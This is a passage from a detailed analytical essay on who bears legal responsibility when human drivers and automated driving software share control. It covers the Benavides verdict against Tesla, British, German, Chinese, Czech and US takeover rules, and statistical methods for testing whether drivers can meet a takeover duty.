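In a motion after the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that it had given McGee clear and repeated warnings. Drivers had to enable Autosteer on the touchscreen before first using it. Whenever they engaged it, the car displayed a message to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. About a minute before the crash, the car also displayed an alert that cruise control would not brake while McGee was pressing the accelerator.

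Tesla added that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers." It said that if juries punish carmakers for the few people whom a safety feature emboldens, carmakers will abandon features that protect everyone else. A plaintiffs' lawyers' association replied that liability encourages innovation by rewarding safer designs (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

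The warnings are a good reason to blame McGee, who understood his job and ignored it, but they are a weaker defence for Tesla. Benavides and Angulo never saw them and hadn't agreed to anything. After more than twenty lockouts, Tesla's records showed that warnings weren't working on McGee. A longer lockout would have cost Tesla little, and one of the plaintiffs' experts thought it would have prevented the crash. That is plausible but hard to prove, because the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even in a car without Autopilot.

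Warnings are even less effective when the driver is trying to help, as the Volvo experiment showed. A carmaker that relies on them in such cases is passing on a risk that the driver can't reduce but the carmaker could.

The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive damages have no legal basis, partly because the jury found McGee primarily responsible. But a company can bear the smaller share of fault for a crash and still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. The appeals court has to decide whether Tesla's conduct met Florida's high standard for punitive damages.

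### Paying without blaming the unlucky driver

Victims need money whether or not anybody behaved badly. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin therefore considered a system in which the user of a fully automated car has no duty to intervene but still bears some of the cost of crashes. They think this is fair, because anyone who uses a car knowingly exposes other people to risk. But every user does that, so they would spread the cost over all users through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based partly on distance:

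*yearly charge = kilometres travelled × crashes per kilometre × average cost of a crash*

Suppose automated cars had injury crashes at the old German rate of one per 1.46 million kilometres, and each crash cost €100,000. If users shared the cost in proportion to distance travelled, someone who travelled 15,000 kilometres a year would pay about €1,030 annually. If users were personally liable instead, she would pay nothing in most years but have a 1-in-97 chance each year of a €100,000 bill.

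One could defend personal liability by appealing to *moral luck*, the idea that chance can affect how much blame a person deserves. The philosopher Thomas Nagel discussed drivers who hit a child that runs into the road. A driver who is not at fault will feel terrible but has no reason to reproach himself. If he was driving a little too fast, he has reason to blame himself greatly, though he would have had only slight reason if no child had appeared. On this view, using a risky car might be a small fault that becomes a serious one when the car kills somebody.

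Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that no driver is entirely without fault in this sense, since even careful driving endangers others, often on an unnecessary trip. If luck could magnify even the slightest fault, every driver who killed someone would be gravely guilty, however careful he had been. Hardly anyone believes this, and neither does Nagel. A defender of moral luck could answer that luck matters more as the fault gets worse, with no sharp threshold. But someone who was merely sitting in an automated car would still deserve very little blame.

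Their proposal covers cars that owners have maintained, updated and not tampered with. It extends naturally to a supervising driver who was watching the road and missed an error that hardly anyone would have caught, but not to McGee. An insurance fund could pay his victims promptly, and it would then be fair to ask him to repay some of the money.

If users paid for everything, makers would have less reason to improve their software, so Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin want makers to keep some liability. They would not protect a company that knowingly sold a dangerous car because fixing it cost too much, as in the Ford Pinto case. But they would limit makers' liability enough for development to continue. They point out that even a 5 per cent fall in road deaths would save hundreds of lives a year in a country like the United States.

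Buyers share much of the cost whether makers or drivers are liable because, as Awad and colleagues note, makers set their prices to reflect the liability they expect. The main difference is that a maker who pays for crashes can save money by improving the software to prevent them, which an insured driver can't do. That is a good reason to put most of the cost on makers when the software is driving, and some recent statutes do so, as the next section explains.

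### Rules for crashes when human and computer share the driving

Deciding who should pay is harder when control passes back and forth between the driver and the software. The law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman call this the "awkward middle", and in 2023 they proposed rules for it. They would treat the software as a *computer driver* that owes other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. If it drove in a way that would be negligent in a person, the maker would be liable. Victims would not have to prove exactly what was wrong with the software, which few could afford to do after a minor crash.

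Widen and Koopman would also protect a driver from blame for at least ten seconds after a takeover request, so that she has time to understand the road. Robyn, the attentive driver in Beckers and colleagues' story, would then owe nothing for failing to take over at once. The rule would give carmakers a reason to build cars that can keep driving safely for ten seconds, since they would pay for any harm done in that time.

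Such a rule should also protect drivers who try to help. Suppose a driver takes the wheel after three seconds to avoid an imminent crash and clips another car. If she became liable the moment she touched the wheel, the law would favour someone who sat still and let the car crash. It would be fairer to leave the cost with the maker as long as she reacted reasonably in the time she had.

A grace period does not help a Level 2 driver, who has to act without any request. In her case, a court should ask whether she was watching the road and whether the car's mistake left an ordinary driver enough time to correct it. The maker holds most of the evidence, including any recordings from the camera aimed at her face, so it would be reasonable to require the maker to prove that she was inattentive. In *Benavides*, the plaintiffs accused Tesla of covering up crash data, which Tesla called a false narrative.

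A driver who approves a manoeuvre, such as passing a delivery van that blocks the lane, is responsible only for what she could judge. If she knowingly lets the car cross a solid line, it is fair for her to pay the fine. But if the car pulls out into the path of a motorcycle that the van had hidden from her, the maker should pay for the injuries, because it built a car that relied on her approval when she could not see the lane.

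## What laws and official guidance ask of the driver

Widen and Koopman's ten-second grace period is only a proposal, but some legislatures have already made their own rules. To compare them, suppose a woman is reading on the built-in screen of a Level 3 car on a motorway when it starts to rain too hard for the software, and the car signals her to take over. The law must specify when she becomes responsible for the driving again and what she must be able to do by then.

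| Place | While the car drives itself | When she answers for the driving again | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Nobody can prosecute her for how it drives | When she takes over, or when the time to respond runs out | Passed in 2024, but no car can qualify yet |
| Germany | She is still the driver, but may look away | She must take over without delay when the car asks or the need is obvious | In force since 2017 |
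| China | The maker or importer takes the penalty for violations | When automated driving is no longer active | Draft, first reading in August 2026 |
| Czech Republic | The maker answers for traffic offences | When automated driving is no longer active | In force since January 2026 |
| United States | State law and the courts decide | State law and the courts decide | No federal liability statute |

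### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain has the most detailed rules. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or the road "with a view to immediate intervention". A car that needs someone to catch its errors fails this test however good its software is, and the person in the driver's seat remains an ordinary driver.

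If the car passes and the woman switches the system on, she becomes its *user-in-charge*. Under Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), she is not criminally liable for how the car drives. If it runs a red light while she reads, the government can fine the company responsible for its driving, but nobody can prosecute her. She still has other duties, such as insuring the car, paying tolls and making sure that children wear seat belts.

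When the rain comes, the car issues a *transition demand*, the Act's term for a takeover request with a deadline. Section 7 of the Act requires the government to make rules for these demands. Every lawful user, including disabled people, must be able to perceive the demand, and the time allowed must be long enough to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely until the time runs out, tell her when it does, and deal safely with the situation if she has not responded.

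The driver loses her immunity when the time to take back control runs out. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), she is then responsible for the outcome of not taking back control, but she keeps her immunity if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with her lack of response. So she may be held responsible for the obstruction if the car stops as designed and blocks a lane, but she is not responsible if it hits a van because its emergency stop failed.

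The Act also protects a driver who tries to help. If she takes the wheel early and clips another car because the automation left her no good option, she is guilty only if her own driving fell below what one could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver in those circumstances. This test covers Hart's first question but not his second, whether she personally could have done better, so a driver with slow reactions must meet the same standard as everyone else.

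A driver who claims the immunity must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that her time to respond had not run out. The car's records would normally settle both points, but she may not have them. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes access to vehicle data as one of the most significant unresolved issues, even for insurers. If she blames the car's emergency stop, she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and prosecutors must then disprove her claim beyond reasonable doubt. It would be fairer to apply the same rule to the timing of the request, since the company's equipment measures it.

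### What a British user must be able to do

The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence that closed in March 2026, sets out the conditions for the user. She must be awake, sober, licensed and in the driving seat, and able to start driving within the time allowed. She may use the car's own screen, which switches off when the car issues a demand to take over, but not a mobile phone. Most people can meet these conditions, and the ban on phones fits the evidence on takeovers.

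The Act doesn't set how long the driver will have to resume control, and a draft UN regulation on automated driving systems left the time for makers to justify. The department calls the ten-second minimum in UN Regulation 157 a de facto international benchmark. It asked whether Britain should set a minimum, whether the demand should vary with the user, and whether users need training. It also asked for evidence on how safely drivers can resume control, so Parliament created the duty before the government had settled what people can do. Creating the duty first is defensible only because the Act also requires the car to cope when drivers fail. There is still a good case for a minimum, because the car has to drive itself safely throughout the transition, so a shorter one costs the maker less.

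Another new offence covers checks before departure. A user-in-charge commits it if she switches the system on when it would be obvious to a competent and careful user that the car's condition makes doing so dangerous. A camera covered in mud would probably qualify, but a radar knocked slightly out of line would not. If the car's dangerous state causes a death, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment, which is severe, although she had minutes to check the car before switching the system on.

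None of this protects a driver yet. The government cannot authorise any car as self-driving until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and in October 2026 the statement still needed Parliament's approval, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026). The draft statement requires cars to be as safe as a careful and competent human driver. Ministers once hoped for self-driving cars on British roads by 2026, according to Auto Express' *Driverless cars won't get UK green light until 2027* (2025), but full implementation is now expected in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Permits for automated taxi and bus services became available earlier, on 15 May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

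### Germany's duty to stay ready to perceive

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as printed in Haufe's *§§ 1 - 6g I. Verkehrsvorschriften*, counts anyone who switches on a highly automated system and uses it to control the car as the driver, even though they aren't steering. Drivers may turn away from the traffic and the controls, but must stay *wahrnehmungsbereit* (ready to perceive) so that they can take over when necessary. These provisions took effect on 21 June 2017. Until shortly before then, Level 3 driving had to be considered unlawful or at least problematic, according to a paper by the research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament.

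A German driver must take over without delay if the car requests it, or if she realises, or obvious circumstances should make her realise, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. Suppose the system isn't meant for heavy rain, but the car drives on into a downpour without requesting a takeover. A British user-in-charge could keep reading without committing a driving offence, but a German driver would have to take over if the rain was obviously heavy.

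The German rule makes sense for extreme cases, such as smoke pouring from the bonnet. But it also brings back some of the supervision that Level 3 is meant to remove. Whether rain is too heavy for the software is not obvious to a driver who doesn't know its limits. For the rule to be fair, "obvious" must mean obvious to a person who is lawfully reading. Otherwise, after a crash, a court could always say that the driver would have seen the danger if she had looked up, even though the law allowed her to look away.

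The statute does not specify how many seconds the driver has to respond. In its 2021 evaluation of the new rules, *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren*, the German government explained that "without delay" means without culpable hesitation, which courts must judge case by case. Courts can therefore excuse a slow driver who did her best, as Hart's second question requires, but she has little idea in advance of what she has to achieve. The statute requires only that the car ask with a sufficient reserve of time. In *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017), the German consumer federation vzbv had objected that the draft did not define when a request was timely. For motorway systems, UN Regulation 157 has since supplied much of the missing detail.

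German law on compensation is more lenient toward the driver. According to a 2026 paper by the Bundestag's research service, a car's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for injuries even without fault, while the driver is liable only if at fault. Compulsory insurance covers the keeper, so a victim can be compensated without proof that the driver reacted too slowly. If the driver owns the car, however, the claim still goes first to the driver's insurer rather than the carmaker.

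### What the ethics commissions recommended

In June 2017, when the German provisions took effect, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published twenty rules for automated driving. One was that engineers should design highly automated cars so that they almost never need to hand control to the driver abruptly in an emergency. The commission also wanted it always to be clear whether the person or the system was responsible for control. The European Commission's 2020 expert group, which wanted cars to adapt to pedestrians, also called for a fair system for attributing blame and fair compensation for victims.

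Later rules on handovers have mostly moved in the direction the German commission wanted. The German statute of 2017 requires the car to warn the driver with enough time to take over, but doesn't specify what the car must do if the driver fails to respond. UN Regulation 157 and the British Act both require the car to handle that failure. This doesn't prove that the commission influenced them, and the Department for Transport traces the British Act to a four-year review by the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland.

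Legislators have made less progress on fair blame. Britain's protection for a driver who takes over in an impossible situation is the clearest example of what the European group asked for. Germany requires drivers to notice obvious circumstances, which is harder to reconcile with its own commission's demand for clarity, because a driver may become responsible without any signal.

### When the maker takes the penalty

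Under a draft law in China, a car's maker or importer would take the penalty for traffic violations committed while automated driving was active, according to Wu Ziye (2026) in *自动驾驶首次被写入法律，车企承担激活状态下违法责任*. Drivers of Level 2 cars would stay responsible, as would anyone driving an automated car with the system off. The standing committee of the national legislature began its first reading of the draft, an amended Road Traffic Safety Law with a new chapter on automated cars, on 25 August 2026.

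Responsibility is harder to assign when the car hands control back to the driver. People in the Chinese industry already worry about systems that switch off just before a crash, which would leave the driver formally in charge at impact. If regulators looked only at whether the system was active at the moment of the violation, manufacturers would benefit from switching it off early. The British Act avoids this problem by also protecting drivers from the consequences of what the car did before they took over. Chinese legislators could get a similar result by treating the system as active for some seconds after it disengages.

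A penalty for a violation is also different from compensation for an injury. Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, presents the draft as establishing who is responsible for both crashes and violations, but the provision Wu describes concerns penalties. China's 2023 pilot rules deal with crashes more directly. They make the organisation that uses the cars mainly responsible for accidents and require at least 5 million yuan of insurance for each Level 3 or Level 4 car.

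The Czech Republic has had a rule like the Chinese draft since January 2026. According to Auto.cz's *Imunita vůči pokutám končí* (2026), the maker is responsible for traffic offences while automated driving at Level 3 or above is active. For the woman in the rain, the hardest part is again the time between the request and her first touch of the wheel. If the car is still driving in those seconds, the rule implies that the maker should still be responsible for offences.

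### The United States

American law has no comparable moment when responsibility passes. Congress has not enacted a liability statute for self-driving cars, so courts apply state law and ordinary negligence and product liability rules, according to the National Law Review. If the car asks the woman for help too late, or she fails to respond, she and the maker may both have to pay. She might not learn her share until a jury divides the fault, as one did in *Benavides*.

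The main bill in the House of Representatives, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would not change this. It would require makers to submit detailed arguments that their cars are safe but would create no new liability rules. A subcommittee passed it by 12 votes to 11, and it was still before the full committee in the first half of 2026.

Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when an automated driving system breaks a traffic rule. This solves the problem that robotaxis have no driver to ticket. Regulators can use the notices when they decide on permits, but the law doesn't give a Level 3 driver a protected period in which to take over.

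### The incentive to leave the duty with the driver

Under most of these rules, the maker is legally responsible for more if it tells the driver that she may look away from the road. If it sells much the same software as Level 2 and tells her to keep watching, she is responsible for most of what goes wrong. A maker can therefore reduce its legal exposure by requiring her to watch the road, even if the software has become so reliable that she can hardly be expected to stay alert.

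By a rough calculation, selling a car as Level 2 might save its maker about €1,845 in crash costs over ten years. Injury crashes cost about €1,030 a year for a car that travels 15,000 kilometres annually, as estimated earlier. If the system drives a fifth of that distance and the maker pays for every crash that happens while it is driving, the cost is about €205 per car per year, or €2,050 over ten years. If the same car is sold as Level 2 and the maker pays for only one crash in ten, the cost falls to about €205 over ten years. The saving is more than a quarter of the €6,000 to €7,000 that, according to S&P Global, buyers paid for early Level 3 systems.

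Legislators can reduce the incentive without abolishing Level 2. UN Regulation 171, for example, requires makers to monitor drivers as well as tell them to watch. From 7 January 2027, British law will also reserve words such as "self-driving" and "autonomous" for cars the government has authorised or listed as able to drive themselves. The Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) explains that misleading marketing can make drivers think they need not pay attention. The rule would apparently prevent Tesla from advertising its Level 2 system in Britain as "Full Self-Driving", even with "Supervised" attached. A business that breaks the rule commits an offence punishable by up to two years in prison.

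These measures help drivers understand the duty and keep to it, but they don't shift the cost of errors that even an attentive driver would miss to the manufacturer. To do that, a legislature would have to hold the manufacturer liable for those errors at Level 2 as well. The manufacturer would then gain much less by choosing the lower level.

### Why BMW and Mercedes-Benz retreated

This incentive may have contributed to the German carmakers' retreat from Level 3. The National Law Review states that some carmakers left Level 3 because of the liability risk, though it names none. S&P Global lists liability, high development costs and regulatory hurdles among the reasons for the industry's shift towards Level 2.

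BMW, which is dropping its Level 3 system from this year's updated 7 Series, gave a different reason. Joachim Post, its head of research and development, said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable, but that BMW would pursue it if a viable business model emerged. S&P Global expected Mercedes-Benz to drop Drive Pilot from its updated S-Class and EQS, and pointed to the narrow conditions in which the system worked, even after its top speed in Germany rose to 95 kilometres per hour. Stellantis shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025, citing cost, the difficulty of validating the system and limited customer interest.

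The calculation above also favours the companies' account, though they have a reason to talk about demand rather than liability, because admitting to a fear of lawsuits might suggest that they doubt their own systems. A system that works only on certain motorways, in good weather and at low speed might drive 2 per cent of an owner's distance. Crashes would then cost the maker about €20 a year, even if it paid for all of them. The true figure may be lower, since motorways usually have fewer injury crashes per kilometre than other roads. A single huge verdict could upset this estimate, which would worry a cautious company, but ordinary crash costs do not look large enough to make a €6,000 option unprofitable.

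The timing also suggests that liability was not the main cause. Germany's rules for Level 3 drivers had been in place since 2017, before either company sold such a system, but the alternative to Level 3 had changed by 2026. BMW can now sell a Level 2 system that drives hands-free on motorways at up to 130 kilometres per hour, for a fraction of the price of its Level 3 system. Other companies in China and North America still plan to sell Level 3 cars, even though China's draft would hold them responsible for violations.

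Liability and cost are hard to separate fully. A maker that tells drivers they can look away has to pay for extra sensors, computers and testing, partly because it will be held responsible for the result. The best-supported explanation is that BMW and Mercedes-Benz found too few customers willing to pay the added cost of a system they could rarely use. The legal difference between the levels probably made the cheaper product more attractive, but there is little evidence that it would have led them to leave a profitable market.

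## How to test a duty before imposing it

Britain's Parliament created a legal duty to take over from an automated car before the government had settled how long people need to do it. Nyholm and Smids recommend testing a duty before imposing it, by first working out exactly what the driver would have to do and then judging whether most operators could do it. Both steps are hard, because "take over when the car asks" covers dozens of different tasks and "most operators" could mean 51 per cent of them or 99 per cent.

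Engineers have already developed parts of a fuller procedure. The *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009), from the European carmakers' association ACEA, explains how to check that drivers can control a driver assistance system. EUCAR (2022), the carmakers' joint research body, published a later code for Level 3. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronic systems in cars, includes a scale of how easily drivers can cope with a fault. The table combines these with Nyholm and Smids's two steps, with gaps filled by inference.

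| Step | What to establish | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the driver must notice, decide and do, and by when | Nyholm and Smids |
| Conditions | Speed, traffic, weather, and what the driver was doing beforehand | ISO 26262, in part |
| Population | Whether everyone allowed to use the car can do it | Nyholm and Smids, EUCAR; testing the weakest groups separately is inference |
| Success rate | What share must succeed | ISO 26262; tying the share to the harm a failure does is inference |
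| Trial | Whether ordinary people reach that rate | ACEA, EUCAR |
| Foreseeable misuse | How people will actually use the system | ACEA, EUCAR |
| Cost to the driver | What the duty takes from the driver | Inference from the argument about burden |
| Fallback | What happens if the driver fails | UN Regulation 157 for Level 3; requiring it for other duties is inference |
| Review | Whether drivers still succeed after months of use | EUCAR; withdrawing the duty if they don't is inference |

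A duty that fails one step may pass after a redesign. A longer warning makes the task easier, and a better fallback lowers the success rate required to pass.

Drivers also have to know what the duty is. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* describes research on whether drivers understood proposed wording for the Highway Code, the British guide to the rules of the road. According to the UK government's summary, people wanted precise wording and plenty of real-life examples. They commonly assumed they would never own an automated car, and didn't necessarily expect to read the update. It is sensible to run this kind of test before imposing a duty, and the findings suggest that the car or the dealer has to explain the duty as well. But the test covers only understanding, which may not be enough, since the drivers who crashed in the Volvo experiment had heard the rules.

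### How many drivers are "most drivers"

"The average driver" and "most" operators are different standards, though Nyholm and Smids write as if they were the same. The takeover times used earlier average 3.3 seconds, with a long tail of slow responses. If the car allows exactly 3.3 seconds, the average driver just manages to act in time, but about 42 per cent of drivers don't. The car would have to allow 5.9 seconds for 95 per cent of drivers to act in time, and 7.8 seconds for 99 per cent.

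Banks and colleagues explain that designers commonly provide for everyone between the 5th percentile of women and the 95th percentile of men. This is better than designing for the average, but it suits seats better than duties. A seat has to fit both small and large people, while a deadline only has to allow for slow drivers, and one set for the 95th percentile still leaves out one driver in twenty.

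A duty usually makes several demands. If a takeover makes five unrelated demands and 95 per cent of people can meet each one, only 77 per cent can meet all five. In practice, the same people tend to have trouble with several demands, so fewer people fail overall, but the failures are more concentrated among people who are old or disabled.

An overall success rate can hide a high failure rate in one group of drivers. Suppose a tenth of drivers are over 75, and 95 per cent of younger drivers can do a task but only 60 per cent of the older ones can. The overall rate is 91.5 per cent. A regulator that required 90 per cent would approve the duty, although four in ten of the older drivers could not perform it.

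EUCAR asks developers whether people without a full range of hearing can perceive the warning tones, and whether an elderly, ill or motion-sick driver could still control the car if the system failed. If a group cannot do the task, developers should first redesign it. A vibrating seat can alert a driver who is hard of hearing, and an earlier request helps anyone who is slow to respond. Developers should bar the group from the feature only as a last resort, since many of its members have the most to gain from it.

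Even a very high success rate leaves open Hart's second question, whether this particular driver could have succeeded. Some people also can't meet the requirement to read a number plate at a distance, but they learn this from an eyesight test before they drive, whereas someone who can't take over in eight seconds may find out in a crash.

Researchers also have to test each person more than once to learn whether the same people fail every time. A success rate of 95 per cent could mean that one driver in twenty always fails, or that every driver fails one time in twenty. In the second case, only about 8 per cent of drivers would get through 50 requests without a failure, so nearly everyone would eventually breach the duty.

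### Controllability

Car engineers call a driver's ability to avoid harm when something goes wrong *controllability*. The ISO 26262 standard divides it into four classes, from C0 to C3 (*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). A C0 event is controllable in general. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives the names of the other three as "simply controllable" (C1), "normally controllable" (C2) and "difficult to control or uncontrollable" (C3). At least 99 per cent of drivers could avoid the harm in C1, at least 90 per cent in C2, and fewer than 90 per cent in C3.

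The class helps determine how dependable the electronics must be. Engineers also rate how badly the event could hurt people, from S0 to S3, and how often the situation arises, up to E4. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), the three numbers add up to at most 10, and an event that reaches 10 requires the strictest safety level, D. At that level, dangerous hardware failures must occur less than once in 100 million hours of operation. If engineers rate the same event C2 because they think most drivers could handle it, the total drops to 9 and the required level to C.

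A carmaker that takes an optimistic view of what drivers can do therefore has a weaker requirement to meet. If that view is wrong, the driver and the people around her bear the extra risk, so the test of her ability matters. This is also a reason not to leave the test entirely to the company that benefits from a favorable result.

Engineers can also weaken the requirement, perhaps unintentionally, by describing the situation very narrowly. Roadworks are common, but "roadworks at night, in rain, behind a lorry" are rare and so get a lower frequency rating. An analyst who divides the problem into enough rare cases may find that none of them needs strong protection, so regulators should check the total across the cases.

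According to *On the Application of ISO 26262*, the standard assumes an average driver in suitable condition with ordinary training. *Re-imagining ISO 26262* adds that the classes presuppose an attentive driver. A Level 3 driver who is lawfully reading is not attentive in this sense. *On the Application of ISO 26262* concludes that the rating will generally rise to C3 at Level 3 and above, because the person inside may be unable to control the car at all. C3 seems the right starting point for any failure that comes without notice. A maker who wants a lower rating because the driver can help should have to prove that she can.

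### Twenty drivers out of twenty

The European code of 2009 grew out of research projects that began in 1998. Companies apply it voluntarily, which RESPONSE 3, the project that wrote it, calls self-commitment. In the code, ACEA lists three ways to give the final proof that drivers can control a system. A panel of experts can judge it, the development team can recommend approval directly, or the company can test it with "naive" subjects, ordinary people with no inside knowledge of the system. A company can therefore follow the code without testing ordinary drivers at this final stage.

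For companies that do run a test, the code gives an example of what would prove class C2: at least 20 valid runs by different drivers, all of them successful. If a share *p* of all drivers could cope, and the company picks its volunteers at random, then:

*chance that n drivers in a row succeed = pⁿ*

With *p* at 85 per cent and 20 drivers, this comes to 3.9 per cent. Twenty successes would therefore be surprising if only 85 per cent of drivers could cope, which makes them fairly good evidence that the true share is higher. They are weaker evidence for 90 per cent, the figure that defines C2. Turning the formula round gives the number of drivers needed to support any given share with 95 per cent confidence:

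*n = log(0.05) ÷ log(p)*

Supporting 90 per cent takes 29 drivers without a failure, and supporting 99 per cent takes 299.

| Drivers who could really cope | Chance that 20 out of 20 succeed | Chance that 299 out of 299 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.9% | Practically none |
| 90% | 12% | Practically none |
| 95% | 36% | Practically none |
| 99% | 82% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 74% |

A task that defeats one driver in ten will usually fail the 20-driver test. But a pass doesn't rule out that more than one driver in ten can't cope, which would mean more than 10,000 failures across 100,000 takeover requests. This may be acceptable if the harm is a slight delay, but 20 drivers are far too few if the harm is a collision with a road crew.

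A pass also means little if the company kept testing until it got one. Suppose a task suits 90 per cent of drivers, and engineers test five versions of the warning sound, none of which makes any difference. The chance that at least one version passes is nearly 50 per cent. A regulator therefore needs to see every trial, including the failures.

According to the code, proving C1 by testing drivers would take too much effort, and companies commonly rely on expert judgment to separate C1 from C2. The effort is considerable, because every new design would need another 299 people, and a single failure raises the number to 473. But at €1,000 a person, a trial with 299 drivers would cost about €300,000, which is small compared with the harm a mistake could do in a system that may go into hundreds of thousands of cars.

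### What counts as a success

Under the code, a driver succeeds by avoiding the crash. This criterion is clear but crude, since a driver who swerves round an obstacle and forces a motorcyclist onto the verge also succeeds.

*Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving* (Naujoks, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2018) offers a finer measure. Trained raters watch a video of each takeover and score it from 1 to 10. A perfect takeover scores 1, and small imprecisions such as steering with one hand score 2 or 3. Driving errors, such as changing lanes without looking in the mirror, score 4 to 6. Endangering anybody scores 7 to 9, and a collision or loss of control scores 10. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) also goes beyond speed, adding measures of the quality of the driving and drivers'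 own ratings of it.

Naujoks and colleagues tell raters to record an error even if the driver could not have prevented it. If the car leaves so little time that anybody would have to brake violently, the braking still counts against the takeover. This rule is right for a test of the duty, because the cyclist behind is in danger whoever is at fault. A poor score shows that the driver, the car and the situation together produced a dangerous result, so the rule would be wrong in court, where lawyers could easily mistake the score for evidence that the driver performed badly.

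### What a short trial leaves out

*PADA-AD Test* (Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard takeover test developed in a project of the German car industry's research association. The driver does a visual puzzle on a screen while her simulated car travels along a three-lane motorway at 100 kilometres per hour. After about 45 seconds the car asks her to take over, and in most cases four striped beacons appear across her lane 221 metres ahead, which gives her eight seconds to respond. She may have to move one or two lanes to the left or right, and sometimes brake first for a car coming up from behind. In four of the twelve takeovers she doesn't need to change lanes, so she can't just learn to change lanes every time.

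This method is good for its intended purpose of comparing two warning designs, but Schömig and colleagues don't intend it for the final approval of a system. They suggest at least ten people per design, for economy, and their oldest age group is everyone over 55, so a trial could follow their advice without including anybody over 60.

Schömig and colleagues' volunteers complete the whole course in about 15 minutes. Someone whose car asks for help once a month would need a year to get as much practice. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the researchers told drivers beforehand what the system could and couldn't do. The drivers then did nine takeovers, each between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation started.

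Only the first request is a real surprise to a driver, and even that one may not be, since people who volunteer for a driving experiment expect something to happen. Repeating the request can show whether the same people keep failing, but 12 takeovers by each of 20 drivers don't provide the same evidence as one takeover by each of 240 drivers. A company that wants to test 299 surprise takeovers needs 299 people.

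Researchers can easily include fatigue by running the test late in the evening, after two hours of automated driving. ISO 26262 assumes a driver in good condition, so a company that follows the standard has little reason to do this. But people tend to relax in a Level 3 car, so testing only fresh drivers leaves out the condition drivers will normally be in.

Habit is the hardest thing to reproduce in a simulator. The Volvo drivers in the IIHS study changed their behaviour over weeks, which an afternoon in a simulator could not have revealed. *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic* lists test tracks and real traffic as alternatives to simulators. Both feel more real, but researchers can't stage a dangerous failure on a public road with an unsuspecting driver. A fair procedure would use simulators for the dangerous moments, lend cars to volunteers for a few months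 to see what habits they form, and keep collecting data after launch.

A simulator trial can underestimate or overestimate how well drivers would do in traffic. Volunteers may be slow because they are in no danger, or clumsy because the simulator is unfamiliar, so a failure doesn't prove that drivers would fail on the road. But a pass deserves more suspicion than a failure when the trial leaves out boredom, tiredness and long experience of a car that works, since all three can make drivers less attentive.

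### Whether drivers feel in control

Researchers have also tried to measure meaningful human control, partly by asking drivers.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a scoring table for the theory's tracing condition. Assessors rate each person connected with the car on a six-point scale for four things: how much operational control they exert, how involved they are, how well they can understand and use the system, and how well they understand their moral responsibility for it. The table takes the highest score anyone gets on each item, and the lowest of those four is the final score. A driver who gets 2 for understanding and using the system and 5 for everything else would have a final score of 2 on her own. But if an engineer at the carmaker gets 5 for understanding and using the system, the final score becomes 5, even though the engineer isn't in the car. The method may suit a judgment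 about the whole system, but assessors testing a driver's duty should score the driver alone.

In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) searched interviews with 99 people who already used a test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a supervised system. They looked for passages about accelerating, braking, changing lanes or keeping in lane, and judged whether the car had done what the driver had reason to want. They then compared these judgments with whether the driver felt safe or trusted the car.

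In all 37 passages where drivers felt unsafe, the car had not done what they wanted, but the same was true of 13 of the 54 passages where they felt safe. Some of those drivers felt safe because they were ready to correct the car. One kept a foot near the accelerator in case it braked for no reason. Others had decided that the car's choices were better than their own. One was impressed that it kept moving into lanes that looked slower but turned out to be faster. Being ready to correct the car makes a driver a more reliable supervisor, and deferring to it probably makes her a less reliable one, yet both kinds of driver would say in a survey that they felt safe.

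The study didn't measure responsibility directly, and the passages are not a sample of what the cars did on the road. The researchers recruited the drivers through social media, and people who volunteer to test unfinished software are likely to be keener than most.

In the overtaking experiment, George and colleagues asked participants after each drive to rate from 1 to 10 how responsible they had felt, how much control they had, and how well they understood the car. The researchers expected drivers who took over more often, or strayed further from the car's planned path, to feel more responsible, but found no evidence of either. In written answers, some participants said they felt less responsible on a monotonous straight road or in light traffic. Supervisors' attention is most likely to drift in these conditions, so drivers may feel least responsible when the duty most depends on their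 sense of responsibility. One participant felt less responsible when the steering wheel forced a movement on them.

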